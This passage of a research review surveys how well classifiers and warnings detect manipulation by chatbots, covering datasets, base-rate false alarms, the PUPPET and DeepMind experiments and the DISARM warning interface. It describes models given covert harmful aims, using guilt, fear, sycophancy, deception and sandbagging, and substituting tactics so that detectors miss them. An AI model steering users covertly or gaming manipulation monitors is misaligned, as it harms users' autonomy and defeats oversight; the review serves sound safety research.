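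Labeled examples helped GPT-4o more than step-by-step reasoning did in *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (2024). The model scored 73.9 percent on a plain question, 72.4 percent when told to reason step by step, 76.2 percent when given a few labeled examples, and 77.8 percent with both. GPT-5 Chat later scored 72.6 percent on a plain question, although the test dialogues were not the same. Examples may help mainly by showing the model what the annotators counted as manipulation.

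Khanna and colleagues built SELF-PERCEPT, a two-step prompt for naming manipulation tactics in group conversations. The model first lists what each person says and does, including any mismatch between words and behavior, then infers their attitudes from the list and names the tactics. The prompt draws on self-perception theory in psychology, which holds that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do. In their tests on MultiManip, GPT-4o had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1) of 0.37 with SELF-PERCEPT, 0.34 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.16 with a plain question. On the MentalManip techniques, it scored 0.47 with SELF-PERCEPT and 0.43 with step-by-step reasoning.

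These gains are small, and it is unclear how they were calculated. SELF-PERCEPT's F1 on MultiManip is higher than both its precision (0.31) and its recall (0.20), but an F1 computed from those two figures would lie between them. The scores probably mix different ways of averaging over tactics. MultiManip also has only 220 dialogues, so a lead of 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

Elaborate prompts can make small models less accurate. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the intent-aware prompt lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on film dialogues from 62.4 to 46.1 percent because the model stopped flagging most of the manipulative ones.

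### Better training

Distillation trains a small model on text that a larger one has written. Gao and colleagues' version, MentalMAD (called MentalMAC in an earlier draft), uses Llama 3 70B as the teacher. It works in three stages:

1. The teacher takes two dialogues with the same label and combines them into a new one, which inherits the label. In a check of 200 new dialogues, at least two of three evaluators thought that 186 had kept the right label.
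2. For each dialogue, the teacher explains the correct label. It also writes a faulty explanation for the wrong label, then a critique of that explanation. The critiques matter most for harmless dialogues, where a correct explanation does little more than list the tactics that are absent.
3. The small model trains on critiques, explanations and plain yes-or-no answers together, then drops the critiques, and finally trains on the yes-or-no answers alone.

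On the film dialogues this raised MiniCPM3-4B from 69.8 to 78.6 percent, compared with 75.6 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. The gap was wider on the web videos, at 80.0 percent against 71.8. Reversing the order of the stages lowered the web video score by more than four points. The headline claim of a 14 percent improvement in accuracy is a relative figure and the largest of nine comparisons. It comes from another small model, which rose from 75.5 to 86.1 percent on LegalCon.

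The small models also beat their teacher, which scored 72.0 percent on the film dialogues. They had been trained on thousands of the annotators' decisions, and the teacher had not. MiniCPM3-4B beat GPT-5 Chat on those dialogues by raising fewer false alarms. It flagged 84 of the 180 harmless dialogues as manipulative, compared with 144 for GPT-5 Chat, but it also missed more manipulation.

In *Explainable Detection of Implicit Influential Patterns in Conversations via Data Augmentation*, Abdidizaji, Kowsher and colleagues (2025) trained models to find the manipulative lines before judging the whole conversation. A reasoning model read each conversation ten times and listed the lines it considered manipulative, and another model merged the ten lists. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to reproduce the merged lists, then froze what it had learned and trained an added component to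 answer whether the conversation was manipulative. The model scored 82.6 percent on the consensus version of MentalManip, compared with 76.8 percent for Llama-2-13B in 2024. Its precision and recall imply a false alarm rate of around 30 percent.

The new method reportedly named every technique exactly in 35.7 percent of dialogues, compared with 2.9 percent for a fine-tuned Llama-2-13B. That baseline is weak because Llama-2-13B attached far too many techniques to each dialogue. RoBERTa had already reached 26.4 percent in the 2024 tests. On F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, the new method scored 0.53 and Llama-2-13B scored 0.49.

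Contro and colleagues compared a small model with large ones on ChatbotManip. In the small model, BERT turns each sentence into numbers, and a second network, a BiLSTM, processes the sequence in both directions. The model could run on a user's own device, so users would not have to send private chats to another company. Its average F1 over seven tactics and the general label was 0.61, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the large models.

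Gemini scored 0.91 and the small model 0.81 on whether a conversation is manipulative at all. At least two thirds of the conversations are labeled manipulative, so a classifier that always answered yes would score 0.80 or more. The small model tended to mark a conversation with every tactic or with none. It did better than Gemini on gaslighting (0.75 against 0.63) and much worse on reciprocity pressure (0.28 against 0.51).

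Abdidizaji and colleagues and Contro and colleagues each trained and tested on conversations from a single dataset, which favors the trained models. Srivastav and colleagues gave simpler classifiers a harder test by pairing each hidden aim with a topic absent from the training data. F1 fell below 0.15 for several of the ten aims, because the classifiers had mostly learned the topics and vocabulary that went with each aim. Training a detector on film dialogues and running it on a companion app would involve a similar change of setting.

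### When manipulation is rare

About two thirds of the conversations in most of these test sets are manipulative, whereas in ordinary chatbot use the share is probably far lower. If π is the share of conversations that are manipulative, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

If we again assume that 1 conversation in 100 is manipulative, 10,000 conversations would include 100 manipulative ones and 9,900 harmless ones. GPT-4 Turbo had a recall of 0.682 and a false alarm rate of 0.347 on all 899 harmless dialogues. At those rates, it would flag 68 of the manipulative conversations and 3,436 of the harmless ones, so about 2 percent of its flags would be correct. The table repeats the calculation with more recent error rates.

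| Classifier and test | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, films | 68 | 3,436 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 Chat, films | 96 | 7,920 | 1.2% |
| MiniCPM3-4B with MentalMAD, films | 90 | 4,620 | 1.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with MentalMAD, web videos | 83 | 2,288 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4, hidden aims, none named in the prompt | 73 | 990 | 6.9% |
| o3, hidden aims, none named in the prompt | 48 | 297 | 13.9% |
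| Phi-3.5-mini with MentalMAD, courtrooms | 80 | 367 | 17.8% |

GPT-5.4 would raise about 14 wrong flags for each correct one. For half of its flags to be correct at the same recall, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 10 percent to about 0.7 percent. The best-looking figure, the courtroom one, rests on 3 false alarms among 81 harmless exchanges, so the true false alarm rate could easily be 1 percent or 10 percent. It also comes from a model trained on courtroom transcripts.

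Running a separate judge for each kind of manipulation doesn't solve this. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 11 percent of clean replies when the prompt described one aim. If ten such judges made independent mistakes, about 69 percent of clean conversations would get at least one false flag. The mistakes would overlap in practice, so the figure would be lower, but adding a judge can't reduce it.

A detector's flags are more likely to be right where manipulation is common. In the farewell study of companion apps, 37 percent of the replies from five of the apps used a manipulative tactic. If GPT-5.4 had the same error rates on those replies, about 81 percent of its flags would be right. A detector that is useless for monitoring all chatbot traffic could therefore work well for checking replies to goodbyes.

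Rare manipulation also makes it hard to compare chatbots by how often a classifier flags them. At GPT-5.4's error rates, a classifier would flag 10.6 percent of all conversations with a chatbot that manipulates in 1 percent of them, and 11.3 percent with a chatbot that manipulates in 2 percent. An auditor could easily mistake that difference for noise, or mistake a difference in false alarms between two chatbots for a difference in manipulation.

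### Rudeness and polite steering

Wang and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to label a dialogue manipulative if it contained profanity or was otherwise nasty. Gao and colleagues give a similar example from ReaMent, in which someone asks for a couple of minutes to spruce up before a visit, the conversation jumps between topics, and there is a remark about a "stupid cow". A model trained with an older distillation method labeled this dialogue manipulative, and its explanation listed guilt induction, an emotional appeal and distraction, none of which the annotators had found. The model trained with MentalMAD classified the exchange as friendly and the insult as banter.

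The older method also missed a speech to Wolverine, the X-Men character, about survival and sacrifice. The speaker talks of "we" and "them", takes agreement for granted and describes his cause as brotherhood. The model classified the speech as harmless, and its explanation was that the speech contained no threats, lies or insults, which is true. A speech like this manipulates the listener through its framing, even though no single sentence is offensive.

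Scores for single tactics in ChatbotManip fit this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91 percent of the conversations labeled with fear enhancement but only 44 percent of those labeled with reciprocity pressure. The small model caught 21 percent of the reciprocity conversations. Reciprocity pressure means doing a small favor before making a request, and out of context the favor looks like good service.

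People miss polite steering too. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4o to use a manipulative pattern at fixed turns while chatting with people about a trip or a work presentation. Two of the researchers then coded 150 turns without seeing the script. Both identified all 12 turns with harmful advice, such as encouraging a user to share client names. In 8 other turns, the chatbot introduced a topic the user had not raised as though it followed naturally. One coder identified this pattern in 5 of them and the other in 7.

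### Missing context

A transcript often lacks the context needed to tell whether a line is manipulative. Abdidizaji and colleagues show their model's output for a short scene in which one person says "Don't go", adds that they don't trust the man the other is about to see, and suggests filing a report. The model marked both lines as manipulative, on the grounds that they try to control the other person's decision, but they could equally be a friend's warning. That depends on who the man is and what the speaker wants, and the five-line excerpt doesn't establish either.

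Tone of voice also provides context. In *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) used synthetic voices to turn a text dataset into speech and tested models that take audio as input. The models raised few false alarms but missed far more manipulation in speech than in text. Human listeners were also unsure. The synthetic voices may account for some of this, since a veiled threat read in an even tone lacks a cue that a real speaker would give.

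With chatbots, the missing context includes what an honest reply would have been. Srivastav and colleagues could compare replies with and without a hidden aim because they had planted the aims. No such comparison exists for a chatbot in ordinary use, and whether a recommendation counts as helpful or as steering depends on the subject, the user and what the user has said before.

### Disputed labels

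Classifiers can also score lower because some labels are doubtful, as when the test includes dialogues on which annotators disagreed. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 65.7 percent on the consensus version of MentalManip to 63.2 percent on the majority version, and Abdidizaji and colleagues' best results fell from 82.6 to 78.6 percent. Annotators split two to one on more than a quarter of the dialogues in the majority version, so a perfect score would require predicting which label the majority chose for each of them.

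Any two annotators agreed on 82 percent of those dialogues. A person would match a majority vote somewhat more often than they match one other person, so the fair human baseline is probably a little higher. A classifier at 78.6 percent is still closer to human agreement than to chance or to the 70 percent it would get by always answering yes. The remaining errors on this dataset may be due to the labels as much as to the classifier, but a detector that agrees with people this well still raises too many false alarms for general monitoring.

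In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 crowd workers rated 300 transcripts that an automatic scorer had already checked for persuasion, deception and coercion, with two workers rating each of 53 transcripts. When the two answered yes-or-no questions about the conversation alone, they gave the same answer 68 percent of the time, with a kappa of only 0.27. Each agreed with the scorer more often than with the other rater. When the two raters agreed, their answer matched the scorer's 84 percent of the time. That rose to 94 percent when raters saw the scorer's findings and only had to say whether each was correct, but showing people an answer first encourages them to accept it.

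## Do the labelled tactics match what changes people's minds?

The evidence so far suggests that the labelled tactics only loosely match what changes people's minds. In two large experiments in 2026, people stated their views before and after talking to a chatbot that was steering them. In both, the manipulation that a language model found in the transcripts poorly predicted how far people's views shifted.

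### The PUPPET study

In PUPPET, their taxonomy and dataset, Shen and colleagues treat whether an influence is manipulative and whether it is wrong as separate questions. Whether it is manipulative depends on how well the influencer hides the aim, what weakness the influence exploits, and how closely the influencer tailors it to one person. Whether it is wrong depends on whose interests it serves, how vulnerable the person is, whether the person can undo the resulting decision, and how unequal the two sides are in power. An influence doesn't need every feature to count as manipulation.

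PUPPET's 17 tactics fall into three families. Emotional tactics include guilt, flattery and "shame spirals", which treat a small fault as proof that the person is inadequate. Attention tactics include presenting one option as the default, claiming that an offer is scarce and asking for a small commitment first. Social tactics include citing authorities and hinting that peers will judge the person.

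Shen and colleagues recruited 1,035 people online in the US and UK. Each chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). For the investing question, the statement was "Investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial". Participants then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

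In four of the six conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden aim. Harmful aims served the system's owner, for example by making the user more dependent on AI or more willing to hand over data or spend money. Each harmful aim had a prosocial counterpart, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping.

| Condition | Hidden aim | Manipulative tactics available | Replies tailored to the person's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
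| 1 | Harmful | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Prosocial | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Harmful | Yes | No |
| 4 | Prosocial | Yes | No |
| 5 | None | No | Yes |
| 6 | None | No | No |

At each turn in the first four conditions, GPT-4o received three randomly drawn tactics, one from each family, and could use one or none. In the last two conditions, it was told to give balanced pros and cons.

Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, regardless of direction. Giving a chatbot a harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a person would shift toward the harmful belief. The net shift across all six conditions was only about 3 points, as expected when the chatbots pushed in different directions.

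The 15.7 points include shifts among people who talked to the neutral assistant, so they are not all due to manipulation. People also seldom put a slider in the same place twice, and no group rated the statement twice without a conversation in between, so it is hard to say how much of the movement is noise. Smith and colleagues later adapted PUPPET's tactics and belief statements for an experiment that gives clearer evidence of manipulation's effect. People who saw the chatbot's tactics exposed shifted 78 percent less toward its harmful aim than people who did not.

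### Detector scores and belief shift

Shen and colleagues then tested whether existing detectors could pick out the conversations that had changed people's minds most. They had GPT-4o score all 1,035 conversations with each of the prompts from earlier projects, including MentalManip, CLAIM (the courtroom project behind LegalCon), AI-LieDar (which tests whether models lie) and PersuSafety (a benchmark of unethical persuasion).

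| Prompt | What GPT-4o scored | Correlation with size of belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| PersuSafety | Overall persuasiveness, 1 to 5 | 0.137 |
| CLAIM | Manipulation, yes or no | 0.039 |
| AI-LieDar | Truthfulness, three levels | 0.007 |
| MentalManip | Manipulation, yes or no | −0.022 |
| PersuSafety | Any unethical strategy, yes or no | −0.023 |

Only the persuasiveness rating had a statistically significant correlation with how much people changed their minds, and it accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation. With 1,035 conversations, the margin of error on each correlation is about ±0.06, so the true correlation for the MentalManip prompt is unlikely to be much above 0.04.

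These results could mean that the labelled tactics don't change minds, but there are other possible explanations. GPT-4o may have been a poor detector, since the MentalManip prompt was written for film dialogue. If it gave the same answer for nearly every conversation, its answers could hardly correlate with anything. The size of a belief shift also includes changes of mind after a balanced discussion, which a manipulation detector should not flag. Shen and colleagues conclude that the prompts may work well for their intended purpose, and that predicting belief change is a different task.

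They also gave four models the conversation, the statement and the person's first rating, and asked each to predict the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. Adding the person's age, personality scores and other background made little difference.

These correlations are much higher than the detectors', but the predictors had an easier task. They were given the statement at issue and the starting point, and someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up. Their scores were also compared with both the direction and the size of the shift.

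The predictions were not very accurate either. Always predicting no change would have given an average error of 15.7 points, the average size of the shifts. GPT-4o's average error was 14.3 points and DeepSeek-V3.1's was 15.6, while Gemini 2.0 Flash (15.9) and Llama 3.1 70B (16.6) did worse than predicting no change. The predictions gave some indication of who would move and in which direction, but not of how far.

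GPT-4o predicted belief shifts best, with a correlation of 0.54, when the chatbot had a harmful aim and used the person's profile. All four models did worst, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.34, when the chatbot used the profile for a prosocial aim. Shen and colleagues suggest that overt strategies make belief shifts easier to predict. If so, prediction may be weakest for subtle influence, where auditors most need it.

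The study has other limits:

- GPT-4o was the only persuader in the main experiment. A repeat with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced an almost identical average shift of 15.8 points, but with 115 people, or about 19 per condition, it was too small to compare the conditions.
- People gave their second rating straight after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the shifts lasted until the next day.
- Shen and colleagues deliberately avoided extreme topics such as self-harm, and they warn that the data may understate what manipulation does when more is at stake.

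Annotators also had trouble identifying the tactics. Two people agreed well on how strongly the chatbot pursued its hidden aim (alpha 0.80, from 17 conversations), but only moderately on which tactic a message used (alpha 0.47, from 98 messages). GPT-4o had instructions to make its tactic identifiable in some of these conditions, so tactics may be even harder to identify in ordinary conversations.

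### Google DeepMind's evaluation

Akbulut and colleagues' study is about ten times larger and measures what people do as well as what they believe. It covers 10,101 people in nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three subjects and three countries. The study had 3,749 participants in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Across all three countries, 3,603 people discussed public policy, 3,309 finance and 3,189 health.

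Akbulut and colleagues used a different task for each topic. In the policy experiments, participants discussed a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. Afterwards, participants could take a step that cost nothing, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. They could also give up some of their bonus payment to donate to a campaign, back their investment strategy or try the supplement.

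People were randomly assigned to three groups. The control group turned over cards with one-sided arguments and never talked to the model. The second group talked to a model with a covert goal and instructions not to invent information or deceive. The third talked to a model that also had instructions to use specific manipulative cues.

Akbulut and colleagues measured how often the model used manipulative tactics (propensity) by having an LLM judge look for eight cues in each reply. The cues include appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and "othering and maligning" (blaming or vilifying an out-group). They measured how much the model changed what people believed or did (efficacy) by comparing each chatbot group with the card group.

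This table shows three of the outcomes as percentages of the people in each group. "Changed sides" covers only people who started opposed to the view the model or cards promoted. "Strengthened" covers people who started neutral or in favor, and means that they moved at least half the remaining distance toward full agreement.

| Outcome | Subject | Cards | Covert goal | Covert goal and cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
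| Changed sides | Policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Changed sides | Finance | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Changed sides | Health | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Strengthened | Policy | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Strengthened | Finance | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Strengthened | Health | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Gave up money | Policy | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Gave up money | Finance | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Gave up money | Health | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The chatbot was most effective in finance. With cues, it multiplied the odds of changing sides by 3.44 compared with the cards, against 2.10 in policy and 1.42 in health. In health, the chatbot without cue instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. The chatbot's weaker results in health may be partly due to the cards themselves, which were written as focus group reviews that readers may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions in the finance cards. People also rated the health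 chatbot as less knowledgeable and more repetitive.

The LLM judge counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of replies when the model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8 percent when the model had only the covert goal. Yet 49 percent of people changed sides in the first case and 46 percent in the second, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes, so the higher rate of cues had no detectable effect on what people believed or did.

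Across all three subjects and four outcomes, the chatbot group with cue instructions did significantly better than the other chatbot group in three of 12 comparisons: strengthened views in finance and health, and changing sides in health. It is hard to attribute these differences to the cues themselves, because nobody counted the cues in those conversations, and the model with only a covert goal also had a rule against deception that might have made it less persuasive.

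Akbulut and colleagues also analysed each cue separately and found that people were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in conversations that vilified an out-group or cast doubt on institutions and other people. No cue was significantly correlated with what people did. These results are correlational, so causation may partly run the other way. A model might use fear mostly on people who are already resisting, which would make fear look counterproductive even if it helped persuade them.

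The judge's mistakes would also make any real link between cues and beliefs look weaker. The judge matched the human labels 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but only 57 percent of the time on a harder set made up largely of borderline replies. On a small sample of those replies, its agreement with experts was barely above chance (alpha of 0.15), although untrained raters agreed with the experts even less. The 30.3 and 8.8 percent figures are probably in the right order, but a study that relates individual cues to individual people needs better labels.

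Results also varied by country, and India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, people in India were more likely to act on the model's advice than people in the other two countries, even though their views strengthened less. Measuring only beliefs would not have shown this difference in behaviour.

In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, which announced the study for Google DeepMind, King (2026) concludes that success in one subject does not predict success in another. King also cautions that behavior in a controlled lab setting does not necessarily predict behavior in the real world. In this study, at most a few dollars were at stake, and the funds and supplements did not exist.

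### Do some models manipulate more than others?

If tactic labels tracked a stable trait, a model that manipulates a lot in one test should do the same in others. Two studies of model behaviour are relevant, although neither used human participants as targets.

*CogManip* covers 1,000 scenarios, 200 in each of five areas such as emotional support and consumer advice. GPT-4o played the user for four turns, and a second version of GPT-4o scored each dialogue from 0 to 10 on each of the 15 strategies, for a maximum total of 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged above 30, significantly higher than the other nine models. All four are among the more capable models tested, but GPT-5.4 is just as capable and scored lower.

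The judging also included a "resistance index", which runs from 0 for a user who gives in completely to 1 for a user who stays fully independent. Its correlation with the total manipulation score was −0.89, so manipulation seems to predict influence extremely well here. This is much weaker evidence than the PUPPET result, which it seems to contradict. The user who gave in was a language model, and the judge scored both manipulation and resistance from the same transcript, so heavy manipulation in a dialogue may well have led it to give a lower resistance score. The correlation also compares 65 averages, one for each model in each area, and averaging over 200 dialogues removes the individual differences that make people hard to predict.

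Akbulut and colleagues' results are another reason for caution about simulated users. In their policy task, the judge found cues in 64.5 percent of replies with cue instructions when a language model played the participant, and in 30.3 percent when real people took part. They think the gap probably reflects differences in how real and simulated participants converse.

*CogManip* is more useful for comparing strategies. The three most frequent were sycophantic feedback, tactical deception and strategic sandbagging (feigned weakness or concession). Sycophantic feedback was only modestly linked to lower resistance among the simulated users, tactical deception had no significant link, and sandbagging was linked to slightly higher resistance. Fabrication, faked authority and "feint and bait" were rare, but resistance fell most steeply as their scores rose. A detector that counts tactics would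 therefore give most weight to those least associated with lower resistance.

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fixed rules scored what each model did, which avoids the problem of an LLM judge's opinions:

- In bargaining, the model lied if it overstated how much it valued a resource by more than 10 percent.
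- In a debate, it argued for a false claim, and the score depended on how far it moved a jury of language models.
- In a village game, it could contribute less than others to a common pool.
- In sales, it answered a buyer's questions about a product that might have defects.
- On a committee, it had a secret tie to one of the candidates.
- In an email inbox, a hidden instruction encouraged it to bury messages on a certain topic.

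Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each of the first five environments when the prompt permitted manipulation. They compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation over the ten pairs of environments was 0.055, and four pairs had negative correlations. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in sales.

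This average is also hard to interpret. With only six models, a single rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance is an unlikely explanation, and no pair exceeded 0.55, so a moderate shared tendency could exist without showing up. The environments also measure different things. The debate score measures efficacy and the sales score measures propensity, and the two diverged in the DeepMind study as well. Contributing little to a common pool is selfish, but many people would not call it manipulation. Even so, an auditor can't assume that a model with a good score in one setting will behave well in another.

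The causes of manipulation also varied with what a model could do. Zaman and colleagues found that prompt wording and the size of real penalties mattered most when a model could misstate its own commitments or take a manipulative action. When it could misstate facts, the difficulty of the task, such as having to sell a defective product, mattered most. Before running the inbox task, they registered a prediction that it would follow the first pattern, and it did. For tactic datasets, this means a model's score partly reflects the situation it was put in.

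### Is the tactic or its effect the problem?

These results could mean that detectors measure the wrong thing. In the DeepMind policy conversations, a model that wasn't instructed to use cues used them in less than a third as many replies as one that was, but changed about as many minds. A developer who lowered a chatbot's tactic score could end up with a chatbot that sounds more honest and steers people just as well. Goodhart's law predicts something similar when training optimizes the score, but the DeepMind result came from changing the prompt, without any training.

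In *CogManip*, DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced some tactics with others when it had extra instructions to push for a particular outcome or keep the user talking. It used less fabrication, faked authority, and feint and bait, but it used more emotional blackmail and encouraged more dependence, and the simulated user's resistance fell. A detector that covered only false information would have recorded an improvement.

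A model can also influence people without any labeled tactic, by choosing which true things to mention. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the amount of factual information in a model's replies did more to persuade people than tailoring the message to them. A chatbot that secretly favors a risky fund can give three accurate reasons to buy it and leave out the drawbacks. If manipulation includes hiding one's aim, this is manipulation, even though an annotator would find no labeled tactic in any sentence. Tactic labels mostly cover the other half of the definition, exploiting a weakness.

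Another view, which underlies Akbulut and colleagues' idea of process harm, is that some tactics are wrong whether or not they work. Someone who tells a lie that nobody believes has still lied. On this view, a near-zero correlation with belief shift does not make a guilt-tripping detector worthless. Measuring tactics also has a practical advantage, since developers can do it before release, while a model's effects on the public appear only afterwards.

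This defense is convincing for gaslighting and false claims of authority. It is much less convincing for PUPPET's "hope" tactic, which means describing an inspiring future, or for truthfully saying that an option is popular. PUPPET's prosocial conditions illustrate the disagreement. If a chatbot used guilt to get a lonely user to phone a friend, someone who cares only about process would object to the guilt, while someone who cares only about outcomes might be pleased. Shen and colleagues leave room for both views, because they judge the morality of an influence partly by whose interests it serves.

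Treating a manipulative tactic as wrong in itself also puts more weight on the labels. Researchers could check a tactic score against belief shifts and correct it if it were a proxy for influence, but on this view they can check it only against people's judgement that the tactic is present, which is often unreliable. An alpha of 0.47 between two trained annotators is a poor basis for accusing a chatbot of using a particular tactic.

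Researchers haven't shown that the labeled tactics are harmless or ineffective, either. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, manipulative goodbyes boosted people's engagement after the farewell by up to 14 times. Unlike the studies of advice, this experiment assigned each tactic at random and measured the behavior the tactic was meant to change, which was staying in the conversation. In PUPPET and the DeepMind study, the model decided when to use a tactic, so the tactic's effect is mixed with the effect of whatever prompted the model to use it.

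An experiment on advice could use the farewell design, with every participant getting the same facts from a chatbot with the same hidden aim, and only some also getting a guilt trip. If the guilt trip changed people's choices, its label would be a useful warning of influence as well as of bad conduct. If it did not, a developer who removed it would make the chatbot more respectful without reducing its influence on people's choices.

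## Does warning people about manipulation protect them?

Warnings have protected people in several experiments. The largest effect came from DISARM, an interface Smith and colleagues built to expose a chatbot's tactics during the conversation.

### The DISARM experiment

Smith and colleagues studied 488 people in the US who asked a chatbot for advice. Each person first rated how true eight statements were, from 0 to 100. These were the statements from PUPPET, whose setup DISARM adapts, on which people's beliefs had shifted most. Participants then chose a topic from those where their belief was weakest and least certain, and sent between seven and ten messages about it to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The model had instructions to steer them toward a harmful belief without revealing that it had an agenda. For example, it might nudge someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions.

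A control group of 250 people used an ordinary chat window, and the other 238 used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM users saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, which also identified the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). From then on, a small tag appeared under every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the tactic's name, how it might be influencing the reader and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary styled like a nutrition label kept a count of the tactics and aims. An earlier version showed all of this in a panel beside the chat, but the 12 people who tried it found the panel overwhelming and rarely used it.

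People in the control group moved 15.3 points toward the harmful belief, while people who saw the warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78 percent less. Warned people were just as confident in their final ratings as the control group, but they had less trust in the chatbot's good intentions (3.5 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale) and rated its advice as more biased (5.6 against 4.3). Their opinion of its ethics fell more than their opinion of its competence or their intention to follow its advice.

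Smith and colleagues also sorted the 1,927 messages from warned users into 16 kinds of response, in five groups. The last column shows how the share of a person's messages in each group correlated with movement toward the chatbot's aim.

| Group | Responses | Share of messages | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resistance | Carrying on cooperatively; giving a short, passive reply | 40.5% | +0.28 |
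| Arguing with the content | Questioning the logic; citing one's own situation or values; giving a counterexample; asking for sources | 28.4% | −0.13 |
| Redirecting the chatbot | Asking for the other side; asking for specifics; refusing a suggestion; rejecting a style of argument | 24.0% | −0.13 |
| Showing emotion | Disbelief; discomfort; hostility | 7.0% | −0.22 |
| Confronting the motive | Pointing out a pattern of steering; asking whether it is manipulating; ordering it to stop | 4.6% | −0.08 |

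The most common response was still to carry on without resisting, and users argued with the advice about six times as often as they confronted the motive behind it. The correlation for confronting the motive is too small to distinguish from chance. People chose their own responses, so the other correlations may show only that people who were hard to persuade argued more.

### Where the warnings came from

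DISARM did not have to detect manipulation, because the chatbot wrote a plan before each reply that committed it to at most one tactic and one hidden aim, and the interface turned that plan into a warning. A monitor watching a real chatbot would have only the conversation. Smith and colleagues also tried detecting manipulation that way. Two of them labeled 100 replies by hand and agreed only moderately with each other (kappa of 0.35 to 0.49). An LLM classifier barely agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11), so they dropped it. The experiment therefore shows the effect of accurate warnings, not of warnings from today's classifiers. The warnings were accurate in the sense that they matched the chatbot's plan, which human readers might not have been able to infer from its replies.

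The design may also have made the warnings look more effective than they were. The chatbot had instructions to back off when a user resisted, so warned users who pushed back may have faced gentler manipulation. Because every conversation was with a manipulative chatbot, a user who distrusted everything would have done as well as one who read the tags carefully. Putting the same tags on randomly chosen replies would show how much their accuracy matters, and adding them to an honest chatbot's replies would show whether they also lead people to reject good advice.

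### How much does a warning need to say?

Two other experiments suggest that people may get much of the protection without a detector. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present one side of an issue. The warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by 48 percent. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference.

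Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels telling users that they are talking to an AI, the kind of disclosure the EU Artificial Intelligence Act has required of chatbots since August 2026. Their 1,500 UK participants talked to a chatbot promoting a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Nearly all participants already knew that the chatbot was an AI. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, support rose by 6.3 points.

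Other warnings have failed. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let people choose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that was promoting a fifth of the catalog. Without a warning, 61.2 percent chose a promoted book. With an advance warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5 percent did, a difference that chance could explain. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less. But the banner did not make them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that such labels give a false sense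 of protection.

One possible explanation is that a warning leads people to discount what the chatbot says, which helps only if they have something better to rely on. In the political experiments, people could fall back on their earlier opinions. The book shoppers had no such opinions and little reason to avoid the promoted books, which were chosen at random. In the conflict study, the chatbot was reinforcing people's earlier opinions. This explanation fits the results but is untested, and the experiments also differed in models, wording and stakes.

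### Alerts from a real classifier

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings from a working classifier. Their AI Watchdog is a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat and barks when the classifier, the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, detects one of five manipulative patterns. Each of 150 people had a conversation in which the chatbot followed instructions to use such a pattern in 10 of its 28 replies.

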